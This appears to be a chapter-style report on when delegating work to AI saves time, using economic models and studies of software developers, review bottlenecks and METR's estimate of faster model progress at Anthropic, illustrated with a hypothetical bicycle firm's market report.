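### What people still supply

| What people supply | Example from the bicycle report | How the system can help |
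|---|---|---|
| The goal | The question is whether to enter Germany, not how big its market is | Suggest questions nobody has asked |
| Missing context | The firm's German partner can't repair cargo bicycles | Use the fact once someone writes it down |
| Choice among options | The owners would accept a loss for two years, but not for five | Set out the options and forecast their results |
| Checking | One source counts shipments | Check sums, units and quotations |
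| Integration | Text, chart and advice all depend on the same market share | Search the files for conflicting figures |
| Access | Someone has to buy the trade database and approve the agent's login | Work within the permissions it has |
| Responsibility | A manager signs the report and answers for bad advice | Keep a record of sources and decisions |

Better models can reduce how much of the checking and integration people have to do. Access and responsibility depend instead on what the firm, its clients and the law allow. Even with a perfect analysis, the firm would still need someone with the authority to spend the money.

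Checking an AI's work often takes knowledge of the field. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a case in which an AI agent's code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist supervising it saw that the calculation was physically invalid.

### When delegation saves time

Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours. Setting up the AI and checking its work takes *C* hours, the person accepts the result with probability *p*, and a rejected job has to be done again from scratch. The person then spends *C* hours every time and *T* more hours in a share 1 − *p* of cases:

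average time with AI = *C* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

The time saved is *pT* − *C*, so delegation saves time only if *p* is greater than *C*/*T*.

The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours, and the best published acceptance rate for AI work is 15.8%. If set-up and checking take 1.5 hours (an assumption), trying AI first saves time only when the acceptance rate is above 1.5 ÷ 11.5, or 13%. At 15.8%, with a professional redoing the rejected work, the average time is 1.5 + 0.842 × 11.5 = 11.2 hours, which saves about 20 minutes per job. This gain is uncertain because the true acceptance rate could be as low as 12%, which would lose 7 minutes per job, or as high as 21%, which would save 55 minutes.

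The rule leaves out the price of running the AI. The freelancers earned roughly $20 an hour, so 20 minutes of their time costs $6 to $7, while the spending limit for Claude Fable 5 was $150 per project. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to claims that AI does professional tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper than people, because those claims count the cost of running the model but not of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

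Other assumptions matter just as much. If a rejected draft saves a share *r* of the work of redoing the job, the time saved becomes *T* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*) − *C*. Here is the same 11.5-hour job with one change at a time:

| Change | Break-even acceptance rate | Time saved per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 19 minutes |
| Rejected drafts save a fifth of the work | 0% | 2 h 15 min |
| Attempts to repair rejected drafts add 5% to the work | 17% | –10 minutes |
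| Ten similar jobs share one hour of set-up | 5% | 1 h 13 min |
| The firm delegates only kinds of work with 50% acceptance | 13% | 4 h 15 min |
| The check misses 5% of bad work, and each miss costs 30 hours | 20% | –28 minutes |

Reusable drafts matter most when the acceptance rate is low. If a failed attempt reliably saves a fifth of the work, delegation is worthwhile even if nobody ever accepts the result unchanged. Tidy source tables can save that much, but a video in the wrong style probably can't, and an editor may waste an afternoon trying to fix it.

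The last line of the table shows why a quick look costs more than it saves when mistakes are expensive. A firm can usually gain more by learning which kinds of work the system does well.

### Speeding up part of a job

When AI does only some of the stages, Amdahl's law limits the gain. If it makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

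Speeding up 65% of a job tenfold makes the whole job about 2.4 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.35 + 0.065)). For a 40-hour market report, 26 hours of searching, cleaning data and calculating shrink to 2.6, while 14 hours of planning and judgement stay the same, so the total is 16.6 hours.

A tool twice as fast would save only another 1.3 hours, and even an instant one would leave 14 hours of human work. Halving the human part would cut the total to 9.6 hours. But if the AI's work needs four hours of extra checking, the total rises from 16.6 hours to 20.6, and the job is only 1.9 times as fast as it was without AI.

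### Jobs as chains of tasks

Amdahl's formula accounts for time but not quality. In many jobs, one bad part can ruin the rest. Economists call this the O-ring problem, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They model the quality of the finished work as the product of the qualities of all the tasks.

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this idea to automation. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so handing one task to a machine leaves more time for the others. Suppose an analyst has ten hours for an analysis and a recommendation, and the quality of each is a tenth of the hours spent on it:

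| Analysis | Recommendation | Quality of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, 5 hours: 0.5 | Analyst, 5 hours: 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Machine: 0.4 | Analyst, 10 hours: 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Machine: 0.4 | Machine: 0.4 | 0.16 |

The machine is worse than the analyst at analysis, but using it for that task improves the report. Using it for the recommendation as well makes the report worse than one the analyst produces alone. The model therefore predicts that partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable and even raise wages, and that forecasts based on counting automatable tasks will overstate job losses. These predictions depend on whether people can use the extra time well. If the quality of the analyst's recommendation never rises above 0.6, the report's quality with the machine is 0.24, slightly lower than without it.

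The economist Mert Demirer and several co-authors model the hand-offs between steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person can check only the final result. Suppose three steps take a person two hours each, every check takes half an hour and finds every error, and errors are independent. If the final check finds an error, the person has to redo all three steps.

| Success rate of each stage | Average hours, checking every stage | Average hours, checking only at the end |
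|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

When reliability is below 90%, it is better to check every stage, but above that one check at the end is better, so a modest improvement in reliability can justify reorganising the whole job. The model also predicts that AI use will cluster in neighbouring steps. A firm may even give AI a step that a person does slightly better, if AI already does the steps on either side. A job will gain less if the steps suited to AI are scattered among human ones, because each separate run of AI steps needs its own check.

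For the bicycle report, the O-ring model gives a reason to spend the analyst's spare time on the recommendation, and the chain model gives a reason to let the system go from clean table to finished charts without stopping. The firm can do both, but both choices depend on knowing its error rates.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models software as a series of layers. Lines of code make up files, which go into commits (saved sets of changes), then pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project), projects and finally releases (numbered versions for users). At each layer, the time people have for review limits how much AI output is useful. If agents propose 50 changes a day and reviewers can handle ten, only ten a day can be added to the project.

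Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by *A* while human effort at the next stays the same. Output at the next layer then grows by this factor:

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the share of a very small gain that passes to the next layer, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When *σ* is zero, extra code adds nothing without extra review, and when it is above one, enough code can make up for any shortage of review.

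Demirer and colleagues estimate that *σ* is 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is one half, 2.8 times as much code raises the next layer's output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%. A tool that helps at a late layer can therefore increase releases more than a much more powerful coding tool.

### When a pair does better than its stronger member

None of these models guarantees that a person who checks AI work will improve it. Margondai and colleagues discuss the largest review of the evidence, Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person performed better alone and to worsen them when the AI did. The combination also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

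Most of these experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models, and their results varied widely, so we can infer little from the average effect about a particular job now. The average still contradicts Weiss's starting assumption that people and AI generally perform better together than alone.

A competent analyst who is less accurate than an AI overall can make the combined result worse or better, depending on which decisions the analyst overrules. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right and the analyst would get 70 right. If the analyst overrules 20 decisions at random, the AI would have got 18 of them right and the analyst gets 14, so the pair scores 86. Now suppose the analyst overrules only ten suspicious cases, of which the AI would have got four right and the analyst gets eight. The pair then scores 94.

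Margondai and colleagues consider automatic acceptance of the AI's output the main failure of human-AI teams. An analyst who accepts everything adds cost but no accuracy. Firms should therefore test reviewers as well as systems, by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Trials with software developers

The best evidence on working with AI comes from software development, because developers' tools record almost every step. In early 2025, METR ran an unusually rigorous trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers had believed that AI made them faster.

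METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. The repeat covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, including ten from the first trial.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers | –18% | –38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | –4% | –15% to +9% |

METR doesn't trust the later figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable.

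Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most can hide a large gain. Suppose AI cuts the time by 4% on the two-thirds of tasks that developers submit, and by 60% on the third they hold back, which are of similar length. The overall saving is 23%, but the trial would measure only 4%. Using assumptions chosen to favour high values, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* corrected for such effects and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the raw data. The later trial therefore makes a slowdown unlikely for these developers, but it can't show how big the gain is.

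### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer ordered that merged pull requests per engineer double within a year. Developers could use AI with no limit on spending.

The company reached the target after ten months. Active developers went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12% at first and by about 46% once developers had used AI heavily. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and occurred among all developers at once, so the data can't show how much of it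 AI caused.

The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more. AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance.

Developers did not reach the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But reviewers could not keep up:

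| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, so most of the extra pull requests got either approval without a comment or a review by a machine.

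Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But many bugs, security flaws and pieces of hard-to-maintain code don't lead to a reversal. The company also paid more for its speed over time, as monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request.

### More code, but few more releases

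Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each one who took up an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier. After about five months, activity had risen by these amounts:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
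| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| All tools together | 1,630% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |

The bottom row also includes agents that work alone, which don't publish releases themselves. The developers chose when to adopt a tool, and people often adopt one when they are about to be busy, so their commits might have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two products without AI. Commits did not rise in the long run after developers bought a paid GitHub subscription, but rose by 23% after they adopted Docker, a packaging tool that may itself make people more productive. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the rise in commits after developers adopted AI tools.

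The averages are still a poor guide to total output, because they compare each person's output with their own past output. When developers used agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. The most active developers write most of the code, so total commits rose by less than the average suggests.

### Why finished output lags behind

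Three explanations for the gap between code and finished products make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| People can't review and finish the extra work | Gains shrink at stages that need people, even for developers who use AI | They do |
| Many people have not adopted AI | Total output barely changes, but adopters release far more | Adopters' releases rise by only 30% |
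| Users don't want more software | New products appear but total use stays flat | This happens in app stores |

Slow adoption explains why early effects on the whole industry were small. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI raised the number of commits in the United States by only 2.4% at the end of 2024. Adoption has been fast since then. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study. But slow adoption can't explain a gap between the commits and releases of the same AI users.

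Slow learning might explain part of that gap. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the effect on releases grew gradually, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain grew with use. Later data could therefore show more releases from the same developers.

A lot of evidence suggests that human work is a bottleneck. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot increased open-source projects' output, but also the review and rework that each pull request needed. Scientific American reports that engineers end up finishing colleagues' incomplete AI-written software, and that core developers on some projects lose time to poor AI-written submissions.

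A firm can remove the bottleneck by reviewing less, as He and colleagues' company did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the writer reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written ones. The difference disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it comes from a few prolific people. Among "fleet operators", the contributors whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

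Merged pull requests doubled at He and colleagues' company, so review did not prevent the increase. But besides reviewing code, people still have to decide what a new version should contain, test it with users and support it afterwards. *The Customer Is the Builder* also cites evidence that AI has difficulty configuring and connecting the parts of large business systems.

Weak demand best explains what happens to new apps after release. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found many more new apps in Apple's and Google Chrome's stores, a smaller rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and more apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Users may not want these apps, the apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. These causes can't be separated with the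 available data, which also exclude software that firms write for their own use.

Part of the gap also comes from measurement, because counting lines of code exaggerates the gain at the start. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this figure almost certainly overstates their productivity gain.

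A firm could tell the explanations apart by giving extra reviewers and testers to some teams, chosen at random. If those teams release more and people use the extra releases, human work was the limit, but if nobody uses them, the limit is demand. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and move resources to the late stages, where work piles up. That advice makes sense only if customers want the extra output.

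### Faster progress at Anthropic

The capability of new models is a measure of AI research's final output that doesn't depend on customers. METR assessed it at Anthropic in a study published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff.

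METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

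Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. The figure for models from all developers was only 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only its public models could argue that progress had jumped once rather than sped up.

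The index also lacks equal units, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how the index is scaled. In *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News described the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's finding is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks.

A doubling of progress may require a much larger gain in researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. The calculation goes like this:

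1. Capability grows through better methods and more computing. If better methods supplied half of the old growth and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
2. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally in a standard economic model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or between four and nine times.
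4. New ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold. This matches Cotra's estimate, but METR's own trial showed how unreliable such reports can be.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic, like the rest of the software industry, has had a large gain in labour and a much smaller gain in results. But the third step assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and computing. If the elasticity were 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, even unlimited labour would speed up the search for methods by only 26% without extra computing for experiments. Coding and AI research use different inputs, so the lower value may not apply. Still, the estimate of ten depends heavily on the assumed elasticity, which can't be tested with public evidence.

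### Run a trial on the firm's own jobs

The bicycle maker can avoid the main problems in these studies by randomly assigning its next 30 market reports to an analyst alone, the system alone, or an analyst with the system. It should accept each report into the trial before anyone knows the assignment, and count every report, including abandoned ones. It also needs to pay analysts enough, or keep the trial short enough, that those who object to working without AI stay in it.

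Managers who don't know who did the work decide whether each report is acceptable. If they reject one, an analyst redoes it alone in 40 hours. Here are some invented results for ten reports in each group:

| | Analyst alone | System alone | Analyst with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours for the first version | 40 | 1 | 22 |
| Accepted at first | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average staff hours, including redoing | 44 | 29 | 26 |

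Once the firm counts the work of redoing seven of the system's ten reports, using the system alone costs close to what the pair costs. Without that work, it appears to cost almost nothing. Ten reports in each group are too few to show which option is cheaper, so the choice depends on whether a manager reliably catches the bad reports. If the firm sends the system's first versions straight to clients, seven in ten clients would receive unacceptable work.

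The firm should also count how many reports it finishes in a quarter and how many lead to a decision. Cutting the time per report from 44 hours to 26 lets the same analysts write about 70% more reports. If managers already have more reports than they can read, the analysts should spend the saved time on something else.
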